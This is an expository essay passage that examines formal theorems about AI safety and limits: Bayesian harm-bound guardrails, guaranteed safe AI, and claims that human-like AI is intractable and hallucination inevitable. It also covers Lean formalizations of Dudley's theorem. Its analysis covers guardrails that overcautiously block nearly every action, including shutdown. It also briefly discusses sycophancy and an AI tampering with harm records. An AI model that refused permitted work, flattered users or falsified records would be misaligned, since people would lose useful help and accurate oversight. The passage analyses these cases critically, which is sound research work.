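The guardrail can now pick a cutoff α below δw_0 and respect every theory whose posterior weight is at least α. (The paper's set is slightly larger, because it compares each theory only with those at least as probable.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always in this set, so for every action at every time,

true harm probability ≤ highest harm probability given by any theory in the set

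With 100 equally weighted theories and δ = 0.05, α has to be just under 0.0005.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It is the largest product of a theory's weight and its harm probability, divided by δw_0. If one of the same 100 theories has weight 0.9 and gives a harm probability of 0.1%, the bound is at least 0.0009/0.0005, or 180%. They warn that this bound can exceed 1.

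The limit on w_t can hardly be tightened. Suppose the true theory has prior weight 0.01 and gives the first observation a probability of 5%, while its only rival gives it 100%. If that observation occurs, the true theory's weight falls to about 0.0005. If both theories assign the same probabilities to all later observations, no amount of data will raise that weight.

### A true theory with a prior weight of 2^(−1000)

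To choose α, we need a lower limit on the prior weight of the true theory, even though we don't know which theory is true. A common prior gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L). Suppose the true theory takes 1,000 bits. This is generous to the bound, since the update that taught a language model to solve maths problems took 7,726 bits. At δ = 0.05, α must then be below about 2^(−1004).

Suppose the leading theory has a posterior weight of 1/2, and a new theory adds one clause to it: "except that this action, if taken now, causes a disaster". If the clause takes k bits, the new theory's prior weight is 2^(−k) times the leading theory's. The two theories agree about everything observed so far, so Bayes' rule leaves that ratio unchanged. The new theory therefore enters the set whenever its clause takes no more than about 1,003 bits, or roughly 125 characters of text, which is enough to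 specify almost any action.

Nearly every action then has a theory in the set that predicts certain harm, so the bound is 100% and the guardrail blocks the action. This is true even if the agent has already taken the action safely a million times. That record refutes the claim that the action always causes disaster, but not the claim that it will do so from the next step on, which takes only about 20 more bits to state. The guardrail also blocks switching the agent off, because a clause predicting harm from that is just as short. The weaker version of the bound is no more useful, because it divides by δw_0, which means multiplying by about 2 × 10^302. A theory with weight 1/2 and a risk of 10^(−300) makes that bound at least 10,700%.

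Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems, and note that simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions, however much data there is. Their experiment shows the effect on a small scale. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions whose average rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all have equal prior weight. If a reward exceeds a threshold, a simulated explosion ends the episode. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost all actions, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent.

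The theorem guarantees that the guardrail's risk estimate is at least as high as the true risk with a frequency of at least 1 − 1,024α. This bound is positive only when α is below about 0.001, and at α = 0.01 it is −924%. At larger α, the measured frequency was far higher than the bound. But when an action's true risk was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it.

The bound also applies to only one action at a time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with an independent 10% risk of harm, has a 93% chance of causing harm at least once. In the experiment, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions at a threshold of 10%.

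*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses excessive caution instead of trying to remove it. Its Bayesian agent, with a prior like that of the idealised agent AIXI, can never rule out that something new will bring the worst possible reward from then on. When the reward it expects falls low enough, it hands control to a mentor. It makes these safety handovers only a constant number of times, and the share of time it spends exploring with mentors shrinks towards zero. The safety theorem still depends on the weight the prior gives the true environment and requires a mentor who is competent in the situations that trigger a handover.

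### When the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true theory has no prior weight. A coin is fair, but the system gives weight only to two theories, which put the chance of heads at p and at 1 − p. If p = 0.9, the ratio of the first theory's posterior weight to the second's is 9 to the power of heads minus tails. Three more tails than heads give the second theory 99.9% of the weight. As the tosses continue, heads minus tails keeps swinging between large positive and large negative values, so the system becomes almost certain of each wrong theory in turn, infinitely often.

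Suppose an action causes harm if the next toss is heads, so the true risk is 50%. Once tails lead heads by three, the i.i.d. guardrail selects the theory in which the risk is 10%. The other guardrail selects the same theory at α = 0.01, because the theory in which the risk is 90% has fallen below the cutoff. A smaller α only postpones the error, since the lead eventually exceeds any given number.

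Even when a class contains the truth, the prior can give it zero weight. If a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, a smooth prior gives each exact value probability zero, so δw_0 is zero and no positive α is below it. The theorem therefore requires a countable class, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Rounding the bias to three decimal places makes the class countable, but the exact bias is then probably missing from it.

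In the i.i.d. case, a system without the true theory still concentrates on the theories that predict the data best, but this doesn't restore the harm bound, because a theory can predict ordinary data very well and be wrong about rare disasters. Misspecification can also affect an agent's own choices. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that chooses between honesty and sycophancy under a mistaken model. Ruling out sycophancy requires a payoff parameter above 0.5 for honesty and below 0.5 for sycophancy, so values of 0.9 and 0.7 would not be enough, even though honesty has the higher payoff.

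### When nobody has defined harm

The theorem treats harm as a yes-or-no event to which every theory assigns a probability. Bengio and colleagues leave producing data about harm to future work. Until someone provides that data or defines harm, the bound applies to an undefined quantity.

They suggest that a system could consider several interpretations of a written safety rule and treat each as part of a different theory. The guardrail would then apply the strictest plausible reading. This helps with ambiguity, but it again assumes realizability, because the intended reading has to be among the candidates.

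Another problem is that the data come from sensors and reports, so one theory may describe when harm occurs and another when the system records it. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories predict the same data, and the ratio of their weights never changes. If the recording fails, the data favour the theory about records. Bengio and colleagues reply that a small enough α keeps both theories in the set until the first failure. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the correct theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, but a small α also lets in theories under which it would block every action.

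### Is checking realizability as hard as the original problem?

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, objects that the bound moves the difficulty into its main assumption, realizability. For a system used in open-ended settings, checking realizability means checking that the system's model of the world is adequate for predicting harm, which is the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

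The assumption is doubtful in such settings. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that a learner can satisfy it only by being more expressive than its environment. That condition fails when the environment contains other agents as powerful as the learner, because each agent would need a model of the others, including their models of it.

The objection is a little too strong. A developer needs to know only that the true theory is on the list, not which one it is. That can be easy to establish in a game with published rules and a few possible opponents. In an open world, developers can make the assumption more plausible by adding theories, up to every possible program. But the weights must still add up to 1, so a longer list usually leaves less weight for the true theory, and the guardrail must then take into account more of the theories that predict disaster.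 This makes it difficult to keep the bound below 100% while making realizability credible.

The commentary agrees that the proof is sound and that the paper states the condition openly. It also defends the theorem as a first step, because a precise statement shows what remains to be done: extend the result to uncountable classes, handle misspecified models, and define harm formally. The paper's title is a question, and its abstract says only that such bounds "could be used to reject potentially dangerous actions". Citing the paper as proof that a deployed agent is safe would claim much more than the paper does.

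### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Bengio and colleagues present their bound as a contribution to "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that David Dalrymple and others proposed in 2024. Its designs have a world model that describes what an AI system's outputs would cause, a safety specification that defines what is acceptable, and a verifier that checks outputs against both.

Andrew Dickson objected that any such proof would cover only a simplified model of the world. Engineers had verified the onboard software of the Mars lander Perseverance, for example, but their proof did not cover the landing or a defective transistor. Dickson added that accurate models need detailed data about initial conditions, and that people cannot easily confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

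*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, accepts that the guarantees are about a model but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. Similarly, showing that a virus cannot infect people does not require simulating the human body. It may be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. This test is cautious, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. After deployment, a monitor can compare observations with the model and switch to a safer backup when they disagree.

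This is a good answer for systems that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids. Someone must still defend the cautious model, for instance by showing that the virus has no other way into a cell, but that is a much narrower claim than "this virus is harmless". In general, a theorem of the form "if X, the system is safe" is most useful when people can be more confident of X than they could otherwise be of safety. X can be an idealisation if people can estimate how far reality departs from it and a small departure does little damage. The response concedes that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what particular individuals do, so much of Dickson's criticism still applies to general-purpose AI.

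The Bayesian harm bound does not yet have the advantage that the response claims for cautious models, because it needs a theory that gives exactly the right probability for every observation, including those that have nothing to do with harm. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories as an open problem. Work on robust bandits studies such theories, which fix some features of the environment and let an adversary choose the rest. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the agent likewise judges each action by the worst environment it considers possible. Partial theories still have to be true, but they can leave out what nobody knows. If they leave out too much, the worst case is always a disaster and the agent is as overcautious as before.

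### The 2026 successor

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. The predictor answers questions with probabilities, and its training aims at a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use would raise those odds beyond a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The theorem is

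probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If the possible predictors are sorted into narrow bands by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C limits how many times larger training can make that share.

The proof takes a few lines. In each band, the share after training is at most C × R, so the overall share is too. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once C exists. It is close to a trivial restatement, and the bound is useful only if C × R is small. Nobody can compute C or R directly, and the theorem requires only that C be finite. If R is one in a million and C is a million, the bound is 100%.

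The case for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards harm. The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, suppose a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and causes serious harm only if it misjudges 100 critical turns with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). According to the paper, independence is only a heuristic. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise emotional dependence, could cause all the errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band had it, R would be at least 1%. An appendix adds that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors align with common kinds of variation among predictors.

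The overall framework still requires realizability. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption with the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a computer program can express any known scientific model. This supports the claim that the class contains a correct theory, but not that the theory has much prior weight, because their prior favours short programs exponentially. The new safety theorem avoids that problem by defining danger under the posterior instead of in the true world. As the paper states, a hazard that the data do not reveal therefore does not count. Designers must also still specify the harm, and the paper remarks that a definition that withstands optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

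Experiments could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but confirming the claim is much harder. Researchers would need a reliable way to recognise a dangerous predictor. Even then, if they drew 10,000 untrained predictors at random from one band and found none of them dangerous, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the share of dangerous predictors in that band is at most about 0.03%. C × R could still reach 100% if training could multiply that share by about 3,300.

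## Proofs that human-like AI is intractable and that hallucination is inevitable

Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that they left "harm" undefined. A gap is harder to notice when a key term means one thing in a paper's proof and another in its abstract or title. The proof can then be correct without proving the headline claim. Several well-known theorems about what AI can never do have this problem.

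van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, state that they "formally prove" that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy" that does not even approximate human behaviour. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after an imaginary engineer named Dr. Ingenia.

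### The AI-by-Learning problem

Dr. Ingenia wants to build a program that behaves like a person, and can draw as many examples as needed from a distribution D of situations and human behaviours. The examples contain no errors or sampling bias, and Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might display in situation s. Given the examples and a size limit K, the task is to find a program A, no longer than K, for which

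probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of choosing a behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) only has to be non-negligible, which means that for large n it is at least 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, a margin of one in a million is enough. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, the program has to succeed 1.0001% of the time instead of 1%. The learning method also only has to find such a program with non-negligible probability.

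This problem, called AI-by-Learning, looks much easier than building human-like AI in practice. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore argue that if AI-by-Learning is intractable, the real task must be at least as hard.

### The reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction, like the ones that linked logic puzzles to attention. It starts from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, whose difficulty follows from a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara. The input is a source of examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a size limit k. One of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

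- Perfect: an efficient program of size at most k predicts y from x every time.
- Chance: no program of size at most k predicts y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and c = 1/2, the margin in the second case is 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30). The task is to decide which case holds. This is NP-hard, even though the cases look easy to tell apart, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless all NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, possibly randomized ones. Most researchers believe they don't, but nobody has proved it. The algorithms that refuted ETH and SETH in October 2026 take more than polynomial time, so they don't settle the question.

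Now suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning. It would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the appropriate behaviour, set K = k, and run M on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times, because M may succeed only occasionally, and keep the program with the best score.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program does clearly better than chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

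In the perfect case a good program exists, so M will eventually find one that beats chance, whereas in the chance case no program does. Testing is also fast, because by Hoeffding's inequality about 60,000 fresh examples are enough to tell 51% accuracy from 50% with 95% confidence. M would therefore give a fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem, so if no such algorithm exists, neither does M.

### Two distributions called D

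Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a fast program can draw examples.

The change matters in the first step of the reduction, which runs M on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. Suppose M is very good at learning human behaviour and useless at everything else. Given examples from the perfect case, it returns a program that does no better than guessing, so the procedure wrongly answers "chance". M has not solved Perfect-vs-Chance, so no contradiction follows.

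Whether the proof is wrong depends on what D stands for in the theorem. If D can be any efficiently sampleable distribution, Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work, but the theorem is then a general result that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, which may differ from method to method. The abstract's claim requires every fast method to fail on the same distribution, human behaviour. If D is human behaviour, the theorem matches the abstract, but the reduction does not prove the theorem.

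Learning theorists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are hard to learn, and people have trained neural networks anyway. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can fit a given set of labelled examples. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) points out that this is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that every training problem in practice is hard.

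### The substitution test

Guerzhoy also offers a test that can expose the problem without locating the faulty step. The test is to replace "human behaviour" with a task known to be learnable and check whether any part of the proof has to change. Guerzhoy first substitutes the classification of photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks learned to do well years ago. Somebody could reply that the networks succeeded even though the task is intractable, so Guerzhoy adds a task that is undoubtedly learnable, which is to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

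The situations are now images, and the behaviours are the answers "dark" and "bright". The formal problem, the reduction and Hirahara's theorem stay the same, because none of them refers to people. If the original argument were valid, it would also prove that nobody can build a fast method for learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

One such method, which is easy to write, computes the average brightness of each labelled example and calls a new image bright if it is at least as bright as the darkest example labelled "bright". It is wrong only when the new image is bright but darker than all the bright examples. After 1,000 i.i.d. examples, the probability of this mistake is at most 1 in 1,001, because the new image is no more likely than any of the examples to be the darkest bright image.

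The rule works because it uses only average brightness, and it would fail on most other tasks. Learning theorists call such a built-in preference an inductive bias. Convolutional networks, for example, have one that suits photographs. The Ingenia theorem rules out a method that works for every efficiently sampleable distribution, but an engineer needs only a method whose inductive bias suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy stresses that the critique leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable.

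The formal problem also sets a standard so low that a few lines of code may meet it for human behaviour, although van Rooij and colleagues write that existing AI systems fail to do so. Suppose a program replies "you're welcome" whenever somebody says "thank you", and chooses at random in every other situation. It beats chance by almost the entire share of situations in which people say thank you, so unless that share is negligible, it already solves AI-by-Learning for human behaviour. A low standard strengthens a theorem about arbitrary distributions, because the theorem then rules out even modest success, but it makes the claim of intractability implausible for human behaviour.

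### Replies and possible repairs

van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply, although their journal, *Computational Brain & Behavior*, published Guerzhoy's critique in 2026. van Rooij has continued to use complexity theory against inflated claims about AI, for instance in a September 2026 blog post, *Computational complexity for hype immunity*.

The proof covers only distributions D that a fast program can sample from. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and its first author present this restriction as significant. It does exclude some distributions, but a fast program can also generate labelled bright and dark images, so the restriction does not defend the proof against the substitution test.

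Another defence is that human behaviour is varied enough to include tasks nobody can learn from examples. For instance, a person can use pen and paper to calculate a cryptographic hash function, whose outputs look random. Guerzhoy replies that complete data on human behaviour would probably include the intermediate steps, or computer code for the function, and either could make the task learnable. Leaving them out can make any task unlearnable, but the task may then no longer be interesting. A few unlearnable tasks would not be enough in any case, because the formal problem measures average success over all situations.

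Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that when AI systems seem human-like, it is because people have not tested them strictly enough. They cite several studies in which an apparent likeness disappeared under closer testing. These studies are evidence only about the systems tested. Extending the conclusion to all future systems would require the theorem, which does not cover human behaviour.

Even a valid proof of intractability would not support a forecast for the next few decades, because intractability concerns how running time grows with n. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but at n = 30,000 it takes only about a billion steps. The Dutch trade publication Computable also quoted van Rooij making a stronger claim than the paper does, that human-level artificial general intelligence is "impossible". The paper accepts that it is possible in principle.

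In the later paper *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) questions the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. Evolution is a physical process that produced organisms with human-level language. If producing them were intractable for any physical process, then either that assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This argument is weaker than the substitution test because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not learn from examples of human behaviour, so we can infer little about Dr. Ingenia's task from its success.

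Some of the paper's conclusions about psychology do not depend on the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues note that many different algorithms can sort a list and produce the same result. Similarly, a program that matched human behaviour perfectly would not by itself show how people think.

### A ground truth that contradicts the model

When a language model states a falsehood fluently and confidently, people call it hallucination. In 2024 Ziwei Xu and colleagues published a proof that hallucination is inevitable, but their definition is much broader. They assume that a computable function, the ground truth, gives every question exactly one correct answer, and they count any other output as a hallucination.

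The proof uses Cantor's diagonal argument. Let all possible questions be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and likewise the stages of the model's training. For simplicity, let every answer be a whole number. Define the correct answer to question i as the smallest whole number that the model does not give to that question at any of stages 1 to i. The table shows an example.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
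|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model at stage 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Model at stage 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model at stage 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Model at stage 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For question 3, the first three stages answer 0, 1 and 3, so the correct answer is 2. The model at stage 1 is therefore wrong about every question, the model at stage 2 about every question from 2 on, and so on. Training can correct earlier answers, as it does here, but at every stage the model is wrong about infinitely many later questions. The ground truth is computable, because a program can run the first n stages on question n and pick a number that none of them gave.

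The argument correctly proves that for every model there is a ground truth that the model gets wrong infinitely often. But the proof defines that ground truth to contradict the model, and doesn't connect it with geography, medicine or any other subject people ask language models about.

The substitution test also applies here. If we replace the language model with a pocket calculator that adds perfectly, and define the "correct" answer as the sum plus one, the calculator gets every question wrong, so by this definition it always hallucinates. The theorem therefore shows that no computer program can learn every computable function. This is a real result in learning theory, but it does not explain why language models cite court cases that don't exist.

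### Rare errors and "I don't know"

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never give a user a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is right about the first 30 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but users will encounter one less than once in a billion questions.

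Suzuki and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem in 2025. According to *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Bowen Xu, 2025; not the Xu of the 2024 proof), they showed that enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. This is compatible with the 2024 theorem, which counts errors rather than measuring their probability. The newer result requires the data to represent what users will ask later, a condition Bowen Xu questions.

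Bowen Xu also points out that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so there are only finitely many questions, and a model could in theory memorise all the answers. This undermines the claim about infinitely many errors, but memorising every answer is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different inputs of 1,000 tokens.

A second objection is that the 2024 definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination because it differs from the ground truth, though most people would call that answer honest. If the definition accepted "I don't know", the theorem would be false, because a model that always gave that answer would never hallucinate. The definition also requires a single correct answer, although many different sentences can express the same fact.

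Such a model would be useless. Bowen Xu gives the example of a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x. People expect it to work out 1 × 2 without being told the answer. A useful model has to generalise beyond its data, and in a changing world no finite experience guarantees that it will do so correctly. Xu concludes from this that hallucination is inevitable after all. The argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can guarantee its absence. A model without a guarantee may still give the right answer, and it can decline to answer when the evidence is thin.

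### Excess confidence in a true answer

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) uses yet another definition of hallucination: a violation of idealised principles of inference, which shows up as more confidence in the final answer than the model's components justify. A true answer can be a hallucination in this sense. The revised version of the paper states that it does not prove that an output "must be incorrect relative to ground truth", although the title suggests that nobody can prevent language models from making things up.

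Karpowicz treats a model as a collection of components, such as attention heads, that each hold part of the knowledge needed for an answer. Ideally, the model would report this knowledge truthfully, add no confidence of its own, involve every relevant component, and give the best answer that the knowledge allows. The theorem is that under certain conditions, no way of combining the components can meet all four requirements.

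In one of the paper's examples, a model's knowledge includes the facts that two countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not the outcome. If a user asks about the outcome, the model could invent a 15% tariff cut, or it could reply that the countries were negotiating a trade agreement and that it has no information on how the talks ended. The second answer contains no hallucination by the everyday definition. Karpowicz describes it as truthful and as using the available knowledge, and faults it only because users may prefer something more decisive.

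The paper proves versions of the theorem in three settings, which differ in the rule for charging and crediting the components and in the condition that creates the conflict.

| Setting | What the components contribute | When the conflict arises |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | Bids to influence the answer | All of them hold the same relevant fact and compete to assert it |
| Forecasts | Probabilities for the next token | Two of them gave different probabilities to the token that actually occurred |
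| Transformer | Scores that the model adds together | Always, under the paper's chosen rule |

The auction version relies on the Green–Laffont theorem from economics. Suppose a group makes a joint decision using payments that give every member a reason to be honest, and it always chooses the best option. The theorem shows that these payments cannot in general add up to zero. To apply this to a language model, we have to treat its components as independent bidders with private knowledge. Karpowicz calls this setting idealised, and it is a questionable picture of attention heads because training adjusts them together to reduce a single loss.

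The forecast version relies on Jensen's inequality. Suppose two components give the token that occurs probabilities of 90% and 10%. Their losses, measured as −ln of the probability, are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. Averaging the two forecasts gives a probability of 50%, with a loss of only 0.69. This gain of 0.51 arises because the forecasts disagree (it would be zero if they agreed), and it is not evidence that the answer is false.

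In the transformer version, each component gives every token a score, and the model adds the scores and converts them into probabilities. The conversion uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. For any two lists of scores a and b with at least two entries,

ln Σ e^(a_i + b_i) < ln Σ e^(a_i) + ln Σ e^(b_i)

The gap between the two sides, which the paper interprets as excess confidence, can be positive even when the model isn't overconfident. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and both components give each token a score of 0. Each component then assigns the tokens equal probability, as does the whole model. The left side is ln 2 and the right side is 2 ln 2, so the gap is ln 2, or about 0.69. If we divide the same model into ten such components instead of two, the gap grows to 9 ln 2, or about 6.2.

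A quantity that is positive for every answer cannot distinguish hallucinations from correct answers. Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap depends on how one divides the model, that it does not show whether an answer is factually supported, and that a different accounting rule would restore a condition like the one for forecasts. This version of the theorem is close to a trivial restatement, because the gap follows from the accounting rule, not from any error by the model.

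The revised paper's claims are therefore far more careful than its title. It describes the theorems as a guide to trade-offs and says they do not show that every model or every query must fail. It also describes a way to control hallucination. Given trusted evidence, a separate check can test whether an answer stays within what that evidence implies, and the paper proves when a computer can carry out this check. The check cannot establish that the evidence is true.

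Karpowicz contrasts these theorems with a statistical result that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. A calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, must hallucinate at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. If a fifth of the facts appeared only once, the rate is at least about 20%. This result is much closer to what people worry about because it bounds how often a model produces false statements, using a quantity that developers can try to estimate. Developers can also change the condition it depends on, since a model trained to hold back when it is unsure no longer has to be calibrated in this sense.

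## Dudley's theorem in Lean: what happens when a quantity does not exist

In Lean, a term has the same meaning in a theorem and in its proof, because both use the same formal definition. But Lean gives undefined expressions a default value, usually 0, which can still change what a theorem means. Two groups that formalized versions of Dudley's theorem, a standard tool of learning theory, had to prevent these values from distorting the theorem.

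### Bounding an infinite class

The union bound gets looser as the number of classifiers in a class grows, so it guarantees nothing for an infinite class, such as all linear classifiers. Yet many linear classifiers are nearly identical and make nearly the same mistakes. Dudley's theorem, which grew out of work Richard Dudley published in 1967, uses this similarity.

Let s be a set of points with a distance d(t, u) between any two of them, and let each point t have a random value X_t. Such a collection of random values is called a process. In learning theory the points are functions, and X_t can be the gap between a function's average on the sample and its average on new data. The theorem bounds the expected value of the largest X_t. It uses two concepts:

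- The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε that together contain s. The interval from 0 to 1 needs 5 balls of radius 0.1, or 50 of radius 0.01. The logarithm of N(ε) is the metric entropy.
- A process is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for all points t and u and every number λ, the expected value of e^(λ(X_t − X_u)) is at most e^(λ²σ²d(t,u)²/2). Roughly, X_t − X_u is no more prone to extreme values than a bell curve with standard deviation σ·d(t, u), so nearby points usually have similar values.

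Suppose we have N such differences, each between points at most r apart. The exponential of λ times the largest difference is at most the sum of all N exponentials, so the expected value of that exponential is at most N·e^(λ²σ²r²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the λ that minimizes the bound shows that the expected largest difference is at most σr√(2 ln N).

The proof of Dudley's theorem applies this at many scales, a technique called chaining:

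1. Cover s with balls of radius D, D/2, D/4 and so on, where D is at least the largest distance in s, and keep the centres.
2. Connect a fixed starting point t₀ to every other point by a chain of steps, from coarse centres to finer ones.
3. At each scale, bound the largest step. Its length is at most the radius, and the covering numbers limit how many different steps there are.
4. Add up the bounds. The sum is at most a constant times an integral over all scales.

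If X_t is 0 at the starting point, the result is

expected largest X_t ≤ 12√2 · σ · ∫₀^D √(ln N(ε)) dε

For example, let g be a standard normal variable and X_t = t·g for t between 0 and 1, with σ = 1. The integral is about 0.54, so the bound is about 9.1, while the expected largest value is about 0.40. Theorists mostly use the theorem to find how fast an error shrinks as the sample grows, and a constant factor matters little for that.

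### The two libraries

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, spent more than two years on their library and wrote most of the proofs by hand. Their main theorem concerns functions with values between −b and b. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function's average on n i.i.d. examples is within

2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

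of its expected value, where R is the class's Rademacher complexity. This bound is vacuous for large networks that can fit random labels, but it works well for simpler classes. For linear functions whose inputs and weights have length at most 1, R is at most 1/√n in any dimension. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is then at most 0.044. The library also includes a version of Dudley's theorem that bounds R.

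*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) formalizes Dudley's theorem for general sub-Gaussian processes, along with tools for Gaussian variables and bounds for least-squares regression. The project took about 500 hours of supervised work and produced about 30,000 lines of Lean, with more than 1,000 theorems and lemmas. People designed the proof strategies, and Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, wrote the formal proofs. The paper describes the infrastructure as built from scratch, but the acknowledgements on the project's code page, YuanheZ's *Statistical Learning Theory in Lean 4*, credit the older library with a lemma used in the Dudley proof. A newer library, StatsMLlib, has since merged the two libraries and contains no "sorry" placeholders or added axioms.

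### Why Lean uses default values

In Lean, a function must return a value for every input of the right type. Division of real numbers accepts zero as a divisor, so Mathlib defines x/0 as 0. It also defines the integral of a function as 0 if the function is not integrable, for instance because the area under it is infinite. These default values are part of the definitions, so they cannot create a contradiction.

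They also make proofs shorter. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c needs no exception for c = 0. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel gives another example, the formula for changing variables in an integral. Nobody has to check that the function is integrable, because if it isn't, both sides are 0.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Lean could require a proof that each divisor is nonzero, but participants in a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) thread point out that this makes even 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) awkward. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, considers a logic with a third truth value, "undefined", but objects that mathematicians would have to give up classical logic. Mathlib has a separate integral that can be infinite, but it is only for functions that are never negative, as Gouëzel explains in *Bochner integral*, a thread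 started by Lavino (2024).

### A Cauchy process that passes the sub-Gaussian test

The ratio of two independent standard normal variables has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Let C be such a ratio, and let X_t = t·C for t between 0 and 1. This process is not sub-Gaussian, because the expected value of e^(λ(X_t − X_u)) is infinite unless λ = 0 or t = u. The density of C shrinks only like 1/x², which is too slow to offset the exponential growth of e^(λx) in one direction.

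The library's definition, `IsSubGaussianProcess`, requires only that this expected value be at most e^(λ²σ²d(t,u)²/2). Lean sets the infinite expected value to 0, which is less than any exponential. When λ = 0 or t = u, both sides are 1. The Cauchy process therefore satisfies the formal definition for every σ, however small.

The theorem itself, `dudley`, has a separate hypothesis, `hX_int_exp`, which requires e^(λ(X_t − X_u)) to be integrable for all t, u and λ. The Cauchy process fails this condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

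The theorem would be false without that hypothesis, but the Cauchy process does not show this. Its largest value also has an infinite expected value, which Lean would set to 0, so the conclusion would still hold. A counterexample is X_t = t·Y, where Y has Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Its tails are still too heavy for the exponentials to have finite expected values, so the formal inequality again holds for every σ. But the mean of Y exists, and the expected largest value of the process is about 0.55. With σ = 0.01, the theorem's bound is only about 0.09.

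The definition in Mathlib's *Sub-Gaussian random variables* includes integrability, so a Cauchy variable does not satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues' definition leaves integrability out, which is sound as long as every theorem that uses the definition adds it as a condition. Anyone who reuses the definition alone could easily overlook this.

### The textbook and formal hypotheses

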